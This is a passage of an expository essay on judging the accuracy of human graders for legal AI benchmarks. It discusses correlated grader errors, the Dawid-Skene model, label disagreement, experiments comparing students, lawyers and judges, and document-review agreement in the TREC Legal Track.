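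Pairing a student with a lawyer can let more errors through than pairing two lawyers, even though the student's and lawyer's misses are probably less closely correlated. If the student misses 80% of errors and the lawyer misses 20%, both will miss 16% even when their misses are unrelated. Two lawyers who each miss 20% will both miss fewer than that unless the correlation between their misses reaches 0.75. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with language models. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly.

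Courts offer a legal example of inferring accuracy from agreement. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used 290 US criminal trials in which the judge recorded the verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.38. They differed in 23%, so their average accuracy was at most 88.5%. Spencer then assumed that judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

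a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This equation has two solutions, 87% and 13%, and the agreement rate cannot show which is correct. Spencer chose 87% and treated it as an upper limit on jury accuracy. Judge and jury hear the same evidence and may share local prejudices. Any such shared influence would make the true figure lower, as long as judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. The trials were not a representative sample, so the figure does not describe juries in general.

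### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

With three or more graders, statisticians can try to estimate each one's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They devised it for patient records, where several doctors had taken histories and nobody knew the true answers.

In their model, applied to legal grading, each AI answer is either faulty or sound, and each grader flags faulty answers at one fixed rate and sound answers at another. The computer starts with a guess about which answers are faulty, such as the majority vote. It calculates each grader's two rates as if the guess were true, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is faulty. It repeats these two steps until the figures barely change.

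The model's result can differ from the majority vote. In a worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here to legal grading, one answer in five is faulty. Two mediocre graders flag an answer and a better one passes it. Under the model, that answer can still be more likely sound than faulty.

| | Flags faulty answers | Flags sound answers | Verdict here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 75% | 40% | Flag |
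| Grader 2 | 65% | 30% | Flag |
| Grader 3 | 90% | 20% | Pass |

If the answer is faulty, the weight for this set of verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is sound, the weight is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the answer is faulty is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two graders judged it faulty.

Multiplying the rates together is valid only if the graders' mistakes are independent given the truth. If an answer is faulty, one grader must be equally likely to miss the error whether or not another missed it. Under that assumption, graders can agree more often than chance only by responding to the truth, so the model counts agreement as evidence of accuracy.

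The two students break this assumption. If one of the 92%-accurate lawyers joins them on a panel of three, the model fits the verdicts perfectly by estimating that only 4 answers are faulty, that the students are never wrong, and that the lawyer wrongly flags about 17 answers. Nearly 13 of those flagged answers actually contain errors. Collecting more answers would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around these wrong estimates.

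Knowing each grader's true error rates is not always enough to find the right label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a 2026 example with three AI judges, in which a method that has these rates but assumes the judges' errors are independent picks the wrong label.

Graders with nothing in common can also miss the same errors more often than chance would predict, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the two lawyers each catch all 10 easy errors and 60% of the 10 hard ones. Each still catches 80% overall, but on average 1.6 errors get past both of them, twice as many as before.

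The model can be badly wrong on real data too. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects cases in which researchers later checked the estimates of such models against the truth. In one, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. From the answers alone, the model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had received one. University records showed that it missed 26.2%. A graduate who hides or forgets a poor grade will probably do so on all three questions, and the model treats the consistent answers as true.

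Pepe and Janes, in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006), write that without independence the estimates "clearly have no basis". Newer models allow for some dependence, but it is hardly ever possible to tell from the verdicts alone which kind is present. According to an NIH summary of work by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, establishing the truth for even a small percentage of cases stops the estimates from depending on which kind the model assumes. For legal grading, that would mean having specialists thoroughly research a random subset of the answers, including ones that every grader passed.

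### Random and patterned mistakes

Whether mistakes follow a pattern also matters when researchers train a system on people's labels. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) simulated this with 3,000 artificial items whose true labels were known. The researchers added errors to the labels to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest, against both the altered labels and the true ones.

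When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network mostly did not learn them, and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. This inflated its score against the corrupted labels, because copying the coders' mistakes counted as correct. If the true labels were only weakly predictable, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers took as a guarantee of good data.

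An AI judge trained on the two students' grades could make the same mistake, because it would learn to pass answers that omit the exception. It might agree with 100% of the same students' further grades while being right about the law 84% of the time.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's on the disputed items alone. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern. The test cannot work for "error" or "no error" verdicts, because on a disputed answer the second verdict is always the opposite of the first. Researchers can instead check whether the same grader marked "error" in most of the disputes, or whether the disputes cluster in one area of law. Neither check will find a mistake that both graders make, since it never produces a dispute.

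### Questions with more than one defensible answer

The analysis so far depends on each answer having one right verdict. Mik quotes US Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasted legal decisions with line calls in tennis, where the ball either hit the line or didn't. The removal example is close to a line call if the facts include service. Without that fact, the answer depends on the court. Two graders who follow different courts can then disagree without either being wrong, and the d/2 bound no longer applies.

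A majority vote hides legitimate disagreement. Suppose 70% of qualified lawyers take one view of a question and 30% take the other. If three lawyers are picked at random, most of the panel will hold the minority view 22% of the time. The gold label then depends on who was on the panel, and readers of the dataset cannot tell it from a label nobody would dispute. Dawid and Skene's model has the same weakness because it also assumes that each question has one correct answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the model on ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe and found that it treated legitimate minority judgments as incompetence.

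Researchers disagree about whether to settle on one label when graders differ, and the case for doing so is mostly practical. A benchmark has to pass or fail an answer, and many disagreements come from plain mistakes that should be corrected. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that, on a limited budget, collecting more opinions on one item means labelling fewer items, and that majority voting often performs well against more complex methods. Experts can also review the labels and choose one for each item.

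Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), accepts that some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird, have a single true answer, but argues that on other questions the variation in judgments is information researchers should keep. Legal researchers mostly discard it. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, found that every legal dataset he analysed had removed all traces of disagreement, often with little explanation of how the final labels were produced. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) merged its legal experts' labels through discussion, and acknowledges that this may have hidden real differences between lawyers.

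A project can settle disagreements between annotators and still preserve their original labels. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a senior arbiter settled every dispute, and the team published all the original labels alongside the final ones. Publishing both takes almost no extra work and lets other researchers count how many annotators chose each label. It does not catch shared mistakes, because the arbiter settled only disputes and chose among the labels the annotators had proposed.

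Keeping every judgment can make an error look like a legitimate difference of opinion. For example, a grader who passes the original removal answer has overlooked section 1441(b)(2), which settles the question. Asking graders to name the rule or case behind each verdict would separate most mistakes from real disagreements. Having them grade the same answers again also helps. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* compares annotators' labels with one another's and with their own earlier labels for the same texts. A grader who changes a verdict probably slipped or was unsure, while one who repeats it has a settled view that may still be wrong. For a test of application errors, it seems best to grade by legal authority where it settles the question and to score open questions separately, perhaps by whether the AI noticed that courts differ.

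### What agreement does show

Agreement is good evidence that graders understand their instructions in the same way. Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) used it to check this in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*. Four upper-year law students sorted paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by style of legal reasoning, and each week the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. When the students disagreed, they discussed the paragraphs and revised the instructions. Alpha rose after the team added a chart that broke each decision into smaller questions, and it ended at 0.63. It could have risen without any change in the students' knowledge of the law.

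High agreement also means that another grader with the same training and instructions would probably give the same verdicts. James likewise links high agreement to clear guidelines and reproducible results. A benchmark needs repeatable verdicts because otherwise a system's rank could depend on who graded it.

Graders who agree closely also can't be making many random errors. If two graders slip independently at the same rate s, they will differ on a share 2s(1 − s) of the answers, so graders who differ on 2% can each be slipping at random on only about 1%. The two students never differ, so random slips cannot explain the 16 errors they missed. The cause must be something they share, such as a gap in the course, a fault in the instructions, or skimming by both.

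## Experiments comparing students, lawyers and judges

Two students with the same gap in their training will miss the same errors. Whether a practitioner would catch them depends partly on whether legal experience changes how people approach a problem. Researchers have tested this by giving students, lawyers and judges the same legal task. Most of these experiments have no answer key, so the researchers change a fact that should affect the decision, or one that should not, and see which groups respond.

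### Law, sympathy and politics

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 US federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Everyone decided an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied the strength of the relevant precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each participant decided one of the four resulting versions of the case (a 2 × 2 design).

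The judges' results first appeared in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The judges had 55 minutes and briefs that focused on one easily understood issue of law. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the rates at which they ruled against the two defendants differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The students' decisions followed the precedent and were not strongly linked to sympathy for the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn also found that judges and students consulted the case documents in different patterns and gave different written reasons.

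So students and judges are not interchangeable, but the experiment does not show which group is more accurate. An irrelevant fact swayed the judges, but the precedent was weak by design, and an appeal judge can reasonably give a weak precedent little weight, so following it is not necessarily right. If anything, the result favours students for doctrinal grading. Whether the Nebraska company can remove the supplier's lawsuit does not depend on whether the supplier is a struggling family firm, so that question needs a grader who sticks to the rule.

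The sample of judges is also small. Each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16 judges, so the difference has a margin of error of up to 35 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Larger experiments have nevertheless found little effect of law on judges. In *Judges in the Lab: No Precedent Effects, No Common/Civil Law Differences*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and found no effect of precedent and no difference between common law and civil law judges. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced them, and this time no effect of sympathy either.

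In the accident case, the judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages, or of Nebraska, which does not. According to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeated the experiment with a language model, the judges followed the law 52% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. However, some of the judges had to apply a flexible standard instead of a firm rule, which leaves more room to argue about the correct result. Holste and Spamann (2025) review this research in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and call the effect of law on judges "puzzlingly weak".

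Judges and lawyers seem to do better when the irrelevant fact is political. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two problems of statutory interpretation to state judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public. In the first, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the defendants were helping migrants cross the border illegally, and half read that they were building a border fence. In the second, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, and participants had to decide whether not knowing about the ban on leaks gave him a defence. In one version the centre offered abortion services, and in the other it counselled women against abortion.

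None of these details affected the legal question. The researchers measured each participant's cultural outlook with four statements, such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". They then estimated how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that result suited their outlook.

| Group | Participants | Average effect of outlook (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
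| Public | 800 | 22 (± 6) |
| Law students | 284 | 12 (± 14) |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 (± 14) |
| Judges | 253 | −5 (± 12) |

In the leak problem, 86% of students with an egalitarian and individualist outlook, which tends to go with support for abortion rights, found a violation when the officer had helped the anti-abortion centre, but only 65% did when he had helped the other centre. Among students with the opposite outlook, the figures were 63% and 78%. Among lawyers, they were 95% and 88% for those with the first outlook, and 82% and 83% for those with the opposite one.

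The paper's abstract describes the students' bias as only modestly smaller than the public's, a stronger claim than the data support. The students' figure of 12 points is consistent with anything from no bias to a bias as large as the public's, and Kahan and colleagues call this part of the evidence "equivocal". The gap between students and lawyers is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points, by a rough calculation from the published margins. The experiment is good evidence that lawyers and judges resist political bias better than the public does, but only weak evidence that they resist it better than students.

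Kahan and colleagues explain the result with "situation sense", an idea from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. They suggest that training and experience give lawyers a stock of typical situations, and that matching a case to one of these draws their attention to the facts that matter. If so, this should help them catch application errors, which often requires noticing the fact that triggers an exception. The judges and lawyers also agreed among themselves more than the students did. Clear majorities of both groups reached the same result in every version of both problems, whereas students split almost evenly over the containers left for migrants. But the statutes were deliberately ambiguous, so this agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

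The judges' and lawyers' resistance was also limited to legal questions. The same judges divided along cultural lines when asked about the risks of climate change or legalising marijuana. A practitioner may therefore be a less reliable grader when an AI answer depends on a contested factual claim, such as how dangerous a product is.

These experiments don't support a general ranking of the groups by objectivity, so any claim that one group is more objective has to specify the kind of bias. Federal judges responded to a sympathetic defendant in one long case but not in another, and state judges ignored political cues in two short problems. Students ignored sympathy but may have responded to politics.

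### What law school teaches and what practice teaches

In *When law students think like audit litigation attorneys*, Goodson, Grenier and Maksymov (2023) compared the judgments of audit litigation attorneys with those of law professors and law students. These attorneys handle lawsuits against accountants over their audits, and settle most of them out of court. Busy attorneys rarely take part in experiments, so the researchers tested whether students might stand in for them.

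One study distinguishes technical legal knowledge, which people acquire mainly in law school, from strategic legal knowledge, which they acquire mainly through experience. Its results suggest that students can reasonably stand in for attorneys when a decision depends more on applying technical knowledge, and less so when it depends on strategy.

In the removal example, the forum-defendant rule and the 30-day limit for objecting are technical knowledge. Whether the supplier should object is a strategic question that depends on how quickly each court reaches trial, what juries there tend to award, and whether a fight over removal would be worthwhile. A student who recently took civil procedure could reasonably grade an AI answer about the rule, but would have little basis for grading the advice "let the deadline pass, because the federal court will be faster".

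Many legal AI outputs involve both technical and strategic questions. A research memo is mostly technical, a settlement recommendation is mostly strategic, and a draft contract is somewhere in between, since a clause can be valid and still concede too much. It makes sense for students to grade a rubric's technical criteria and for practitioners to grade the strategic ones. However, the two are not always easy to separate. Knowing that a rule has an exception is technical, but suspecting that the exception applies to a messy set of facts may come from having seen similar cases go wrong.

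The finding also may not carry over to grading, which is harder than standing in for attorneys in an experiment. Stand-ins only have to respond as attorneys do on average, whereas a grader has to be right about each answer. If half the students are too harsh on a claim and half too lenient, their average may match the attorneys' even though no individual student does.

This is also in some tension with the judges' experiment, where the case depended on a simple legal issue and students still decided differently. Spamann and Klöhn conclude that students cannot replace judges in studies of legal reasoning, while Goodson and colleagues think students can replace attorneys in a similar area. This may be because attorneys and judges do different jobs. An attorney assessing a claim has to work out what the law gives the client, much as an exam candidate does, whereas a judge has to decide what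 should happen and may feel freer to discount a precedent. Grading an AI's statement of the law is more like the attorney's job.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, now an old model, and it behaved like the students, following precedent and ignoring sympathy. *Silicon Formalism* reports that other leading models did much the same, and that in the accident case the model reached the legally correct result every time. This seems to favour student graders, who would judge the AI by the standards it appears to follow. But a student who finds step-by-step rule-following persuasive may approve the removal answer because it moves neatly from section 1332 to the facts, even though it leaves out the exception. None of these experiments tested whether students make this mistake.

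### Reviewing documents

Reviewing a contract against a checklist is much closer to grading with a rubric than deciding an appeal is. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues had senior lawyers, junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers check ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. All three groups had to say whether each contract met a list of standards and identify the relevant passage. The models tested are long obsolete, but the human results are still informative.

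One standard required written consent for any publicity or use of a party's name or logo. The contract required written consent, but the same clause let one side show the other's name and logo in its customer lists without asking, so the contract failed the standard. An early version of Claude passed it, making the familiar application error of getting the general rule right but missing the exception.

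The senior lawyers' majority view served as the answer key. Martin and colleagues measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha.

| Group | Cronbach's alpha | Share of issues found | Share of flags that were correct | Minutes per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 0.72 | made the key | made the key | 43 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.77 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 56 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 1.00 | 82.3% | 93.3% | 201 |

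The outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly with one another and still missed about 18% of the issues. Since their answers were identical, a majority vote among them would have missed the same issues. The junior lawyers agreed far less but were almost as accurate overall, with an F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86 against 0.87. They were worse at locating the relevant passages, finding 54% against the outsourced reviewers' 67%.

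The outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly across ten contracts, which is surprising if they worked alone. They may have conferred or used a shared template, and their 201 minutes per contract would fit either explanation. Martin and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers worked independently.

The paper also omits the number of people in each group, which makes the alphas hard to compare, because Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of graders. If there were three senior lawyers and five juniors, for example, the average correlation would be 0.46 between two seniors and 0.39 between two juniors, so the seniors would have agreed more closely despite their lower alpha. Group size matters just as much for the answer key, since a majority in a group of three can be two people.

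The seniors often disagreed, and the answer key records their majority view, so a junior who sided with the minority counts as wrong. Some of the juniors' 15% of missed issues may therefore be points on which experienced lawyers disagreed. The study also cannot show that seniority improves accuracy, because it measured accuracy against the seniors' own majority view.

In another experiment, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) tested whether a label that should not have mattered affected ratings. For *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, they asked 42 law students and 33 lawyers in Czechia to rate two one-page acknowledgements of debt, one shorter and one longer. People had written both, but each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted". The researchers swapped the labels for about half the participants.

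On a scale from 1 to 5, the documents averaged 4.69 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Thirty-five participants rated the "human" document as more correct, 7 rated the "AI" one as more correct, and 33 scored them equally. The gap was slightly larger for language quality.

The label seemed to affect students more. Their average correctness score dropped from 4.81 to 4.19, while the lawyers' dropped from 4.55 to 4.24. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant for correctness (p = 0.22) or language (p = 0.39), so the experiment does not show that experience protects a grader from this prejudice. Nor does it show that lawyers are immune. Fourteen of them preferred the "human" document and five preferred the "AI" one. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 6% of the time.

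Length also affected the correctness scores. The longer document scored 4.67 and the shorter one 4.24, though both met the requirements of the Czech Civil Code. When the longer document carried the AI label and the shorter one the human label, the effects of these two irrelevant features cancelled out, and the scores were almost equal, at 4.44 and 4.50.

No participant complained that either document failed the legal requirements or would lack legal effect. They complained about things like structure, missing detail and wording, and did so more often when the document was labelled as AI-generated. This suggests that prejudice against AI may affect a score out of five more than a judgment of whether the document is legally effective. However, an acknowledgement of debt is a simple document. Neither version contained a legal mistake, so Harasta and colleagues could not test whether suspicion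 of AI makes graders better at finding real errors. It might, while also causing more false alarms.

Blind grading hides whether a human or an AI wrote each answer, but it cannot help when graders know that every answer comes from an AI. Mixing in some human answers, and telling graders that the set contains both, would at least stop them from applying the same suspicion to every answer.

### Deciding a case and checking an answer

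Most of these experiments asked people to reach their own conclusion. None tested the different task of checking a written analysis, by giving students and practitioners one with a known application error and counting how many of them caught it. Someone who decides the removal question from scratch has to look up the right to remove, and so will probably come across the exception, whereas someone who checks the AI's answer can verify everything on the page without seeing it.

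Experience could help more with checking than with deciding if situation sense makes a litigator uneasy about a home-state defendant before they can name the rule. It could also help less, since a busy practitioner may skim a fluent draft that a nervous student would check line by line. The evidence on deciding cannot show which is true. Document review, in which researchers have compared law students with library students, is somewhat closer to checking because reviewers judge texts that someone else wrote.

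One way to narrow the gap is to have graders write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This makes the experiments on deciding more relevant, because graders have to decide the question themselves. It takes longer, and it works best for short questions with a definite answer. Graders who have committed to a wrong answer may also mark down a correct AI answer because it differs from their own.

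In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character, although it was the factor that tracked their decisions. Graders' explanations may be just as incomplete. A grader who writes "correct statement of diversity jurisdiction" may have been responding to the answer's length or confident tone. The explanation can show whether the grader knows the forum-defendant rule, but it is weak evidence of why the grader gave that mark.

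The design of these experiments is easier to apply to grading than their results are. A researcher could show some graders the original removal answer and others the same answer with the defendant changed from a Nebraska company to an Iowa one, still in a Nebraska court. The forum-defendant rule doesn't protect the supplier against an Iowa company, so "yes" is now right. Graders who understand the rule should fail the first version and pass the second. If a group passes both at the same rate, it is not applying the rule, even if its members agree with each other. A second change, such as making the supplier a charity, should not affect the verdicts. Testing both changes on students and practitioners would show how much each group responds to the law and to legally irrelevant facts when grading legal AI answers.

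## Document review: the same documents judged twice

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. One request might ask for everything a tobacco company wrote about promoting cigarettes in shops. Reviewers then go through the company's emails, memos and reports to decide which ones answer the request. Lawyers call those documents relevant, or responsive. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes the reviewers' job as reproducing the decisions that the senior lawyer on the case would make, given time to read every document.

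In 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot tested how often reviewers make the same decisions about the same documents. They had two teams of professional reviewers rejudge 5,000 documents from a review for the US Department of Justice's investigation of Verizon's purchase of MCI. The teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents. One team agreed with the original reviewers on 76% and the other on 72%, according to Jianqiang Wang's *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (2011), which reports all three figures.

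Agreement among all three reviews was lower still, at 59%. The three pairs of reviews disagreed on 30%, 24% and 28% of the documents, which adds up to 82%. That total counts each disputed document twice, because one review differed from both of the others, so the reviews were not unanimous on 41% of the documents. If every document has one right answer, the two new teams' error rates averaged at least 15% by the d/2 rule, since they disagreed with each other on 30%.

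### Appeals to a senior lawyer

The TREC Legal Track, a series of public tests of search systems, began in 2006. From 2008, each document request in its main exercise had a "Topic Authority", a lawyer who played the senior lawyer on the case and decided what counted as relevant. Volunteers, most of them law students, judged a sample of documents using that lawyer's written guidance. The teams whose systems were being tested then compared the volunteers' judgments with their own and could appeal to the Topic Authority, who decided which judgment was right.

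In 2008 the volunteers judged 13,339 documents. The teams appealed 966 of those judgments, and the lawyers reversed 762 of them, or 79%. In 2009 the lawyers reversed about 91% of the appealed judgments. The counts for each team in Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, add up to 3,469 successful appeals out of 3,795, although a document that two teams appealed is probably counted twice.

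These percentages are not error rates for the reviewers, because the teams chose which verdicts to contest. A successful appeal could raise a team's score, so teams had an incentive to pick verdicts that looked wrong. The 2008 rules also barred appeals over differences of interpretation. A team could appeal only if a verdict contradicted specific guidance from the lawyer or was plainly inconsistent with another verdict, for example if a reviewer had marked one copy of a document relevant and an identical copy not relevant. Each appeal also gave the lawyer the team's name, its reasons and supporting excerpts, so the lawyer's decisions were not blind.

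The reversals come to 5.7% of all the volunteers' verdicts in 2008, which is closer to a minimum for their error rate than an estimate of it. Teams made 950 of the 966 appeals on a single request, about promoting cigarettes in shops, and the lawyer who ruled on that request reversed at least 746 of 6,421 verdicts, or 11.6%. On the other two requests, teams contested only 16 of 6,918 verdicts. The volunteers may have made fewer mistakes on those, or hardly anyone may have checked. Appeals could also do little to correct mistakes that the teams shared with a reviewer.

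Hedin and colleagues encountered this problem in 2009. On a request about Enron's contacts with financial analysts, one team made no appeals and the other appealed only a small share of its disagreements with the reviewers. Nearly all of the appeals succeeded. Hedin and colleagues judged that many more errors probably remained and that they could draw no valid conclusions from the scores.

Professional reviewers made mistakes too. In 2009, two review firms judged the documents for three of the seven requests, and volunteers judged the rest. By the counts for each team, the lawyers reversed 87% of the firms' appealed verdicts and 93% of the volunteers'. The requests were different and the teams chose which verdicts to appeal, so these figures can't show which group was more accurate, but they give no reason to assume that paid reviewers' verdicts are reliable.

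A misunderstood instruction can spoil a whole batch of judgments. One volunteer, asked to find documents about a type of commodity deal, marked 64% of a batch of 501 as relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the other batches. Some of the chosen documents were about football, the subject of a different request. Hedin and colleagues suspected that this reviewer was looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests, and threw out the whole batch. They could spot the problem because the other reviewers had understood the task.

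The corrections affected absolute scores more than rankings. In 2008, appeals on the shop promotions request raised the teams' scores by between 0.013 and 0.277 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the teams stayed the same, but their final scores were far apart, with 0.71 for the best team and 0.26 for the next. Grading errors that shift scores by this much could easily reverse the order of two AI systems with similar scores.

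### Law students and library students

Wang and Soergel used TREC's documents to test whether legal training helps with document review. They first reported the results in *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery* (2010), and Wang's 2011 paper adds more detail. They recruited four second- or third-year law students, who had all had legal jobs or internships, and four people from library and information science (three students and a recent graduate). The library group had no legal experience and knew little or nothing about document review.

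All eight participants judged the same 100 documents for each of four requests. Two requests concerned tobacco marketing, and two concerned Enron's accounting and financial forecasts. Half the documents for each request were relevant according to TREC's final verdicts. They had the same guidelines as TREC's own reviewers, and could not discuss the documents with one another or ask anyone about them.

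Both groups found 65% of the relevant documents. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the non-relevant ones and the library group 82%, so the law students judged about 77% of all documents correctly and the library group about 73%. With four people in each group, that gap is weak evidence of any difference. Results varied far more between individuals than between the groups. One law student found 88% of the relevant documents on the accounting request, the highest rate in either group, and another found 26% on the forecasts request, the lowest.

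The answer key may also have favoured the law students slightly. Where no team had appealed, TREC's final verdict was the first reviewer's verdict. For two of the four requests, nearly all the documents were unappealed and most of the first reviewers were law students, so a law student's measured accuracy on those requests is partly agreement with other law students.

For the other two requests, Wang and Soergel deliberately made half the sample out of documents on which the senior lawyer had reversed the first verdict. All eight participants were less accurate on these, and they also agreed with one another less. These are the ranges of Cohen's kappa across pairs of participants:

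| Request | First verdict stood | Lawyer reversed the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette promotions in shops | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Enron's financial forecasts | 0.26 to 0.77 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

Each half of the sample contained 25 relevant and 25 non-relevant documents, so the drop occurred because the documents were harder to judge, not because relevant documents were more or less common.

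The participants recognised only some of this difficulty. They were significantly less accurate on the documents they marked as "difficult" than on the rest, so a reviewer's doubts are a good reason to ask for a second opinion. But in each set of 50, the law students marked only about one more document as difficult among those whose first verdict had been reversed than among those whose verdict had stood, and the library group marked about four more. Second opinions on the "difficult" documents alone would therefore miss most of the documents whose first verdict had been reversed.

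The participants generally did best on the accounting request, and seven of the eight worked fastest on it, although none of them knew much about its subject. The request was for documents about transactions that Enron described as complying with an accounting standard, FAS 140. The participants attributed their results to the guidelines, which listed key terms to look for, and said they had judged many documents without fully understanding them. The guidelines may be only part of the explanation, because this request also had the advantage of a sample with no reversed verdicts.

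Wang concludes that people without much legal expertise could do document review, especially with good guidelines and a senior lawyer to consult. Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss (2007), in *University of Washington (UW) at Legal TREC Interactive 2007*, seem to disagree. They asked six groups of library students to search the tobacco documents, and a law school teacher with degrees in law and librarianship assessed the documents they found. By TREC's scoring, the best group had no legal training. Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss concluded that legal training may not matter much for searching but is "critical" for assessing relevance "for use in a legal proceeding". Their conclusion about assessing relevance rests on one assessor's experience, because they did not compare her with anyone without a law degree.

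Her examples suggest that the two papers are about different skills. One request asked for documents on lawsuits over memory loss, and a group found a memo about an unrelated trial. The judge in that trial needed smoking breaks, and the memo's author thought the judge might be more sympathetic to tobacco companies than a non-smoker. The memo did not answer the request, but the other side's lawyers would have liked to see it. Lecture notes on parasites in laboratory animals did not mention the pigeon deaths that another request asked about, but they could have helped a lawyer find an expert witness. Wang and Soergel tested the skill of deciding whether a document fits a written request. Seeing how a lawyer could use the document takes knowledge of how litigation works, which a list of key terms does not supply.

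### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Reviewers may disagree because one of them has made a mistake, or because they understand the request differently. Grossman and Cormack favoured error as the explanation in their 2012 article, *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*. Losey, in *Scientific Experiments on Inconsistencies of Relevance Determinations in Large Scale Document Reviews*, lists it among only four studies with significant new data on the problem. Roegiest and McNulty (2019), in *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, also report the argument that variation in document review is often human error rather than difference of opinion.

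The TREC appeals support this view, since the 2008 rules were meant to exclude disputes about interpretation and the lawyers still reversed hundreds of verdicts. The lawyers who ruled on the 2009 appeals wrote in a joint note for the TREC Legal Track that the reviewers had made "many flagrant errors". These sources are not fully independent, because Grossman wrote up that note for the group and also decided the 950 appeals about shop promotions in 2008.

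Wang and Soergel's eight participants had not seen the first verdicts, yet they did worse on the documents whose verdicts had been reversed than on the others. Carelessness can't fully explain this. If the first reviewers had simply been tired or distracted, a new group should have found those documents no harder than the rest. Something about the documents misleads people, so a second reviewer will often repeat the first one's mistake.

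Reviewers sometimes seem to interpret the same request differently, and before 2008 TREC had no senior lawyer to settle such differences. In 2008, new reviewers rejudged a sample of the earlier documents. They marked as relevant 62% of those previously judged relevant and 18% of those previously judged not relevant. (Hedin and colleagues corrected the first figure from 58% after finding a software bug.) Pooling the 12 requests gives a kappa of about 0.44. On one request, the new reviewer rejected all nine documents that an earlier reviewer had judged relevant. Random slips are unlikely to produce that result, so the two reviewers were probably applying different definitions of relevance.

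When a senior lawyer defines relevance, differences like that count as errors, because the rules of the exercise make the lawyer's definition the right one. But that definition can change. In their 2009 note, the lawyers say they refined their views of relevance as the exercise went on, and that some teams based appeals on early black-and-white rulings that the lawyer had since refined in conversation with other teams. A reviewer could therefore apply the guidance correctly when judging a document, and that judgment could still count as wrong by the time of the appeal.

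### When the categories are legal ones

In due diligence, a kind of document review, lawyers read a company's contracts before a merger or acquisition to find clauses that could cause trouble. Roegiest and McNulty asked nine legal professionals at Kira Systems, a contract analysis company, to mark every passage on five subjects in 50 short contracts. The subjects included indemnities and "change of control" clauses, which apply when a company gets a new owner. Four of the nine had substantial experience of due diligence.

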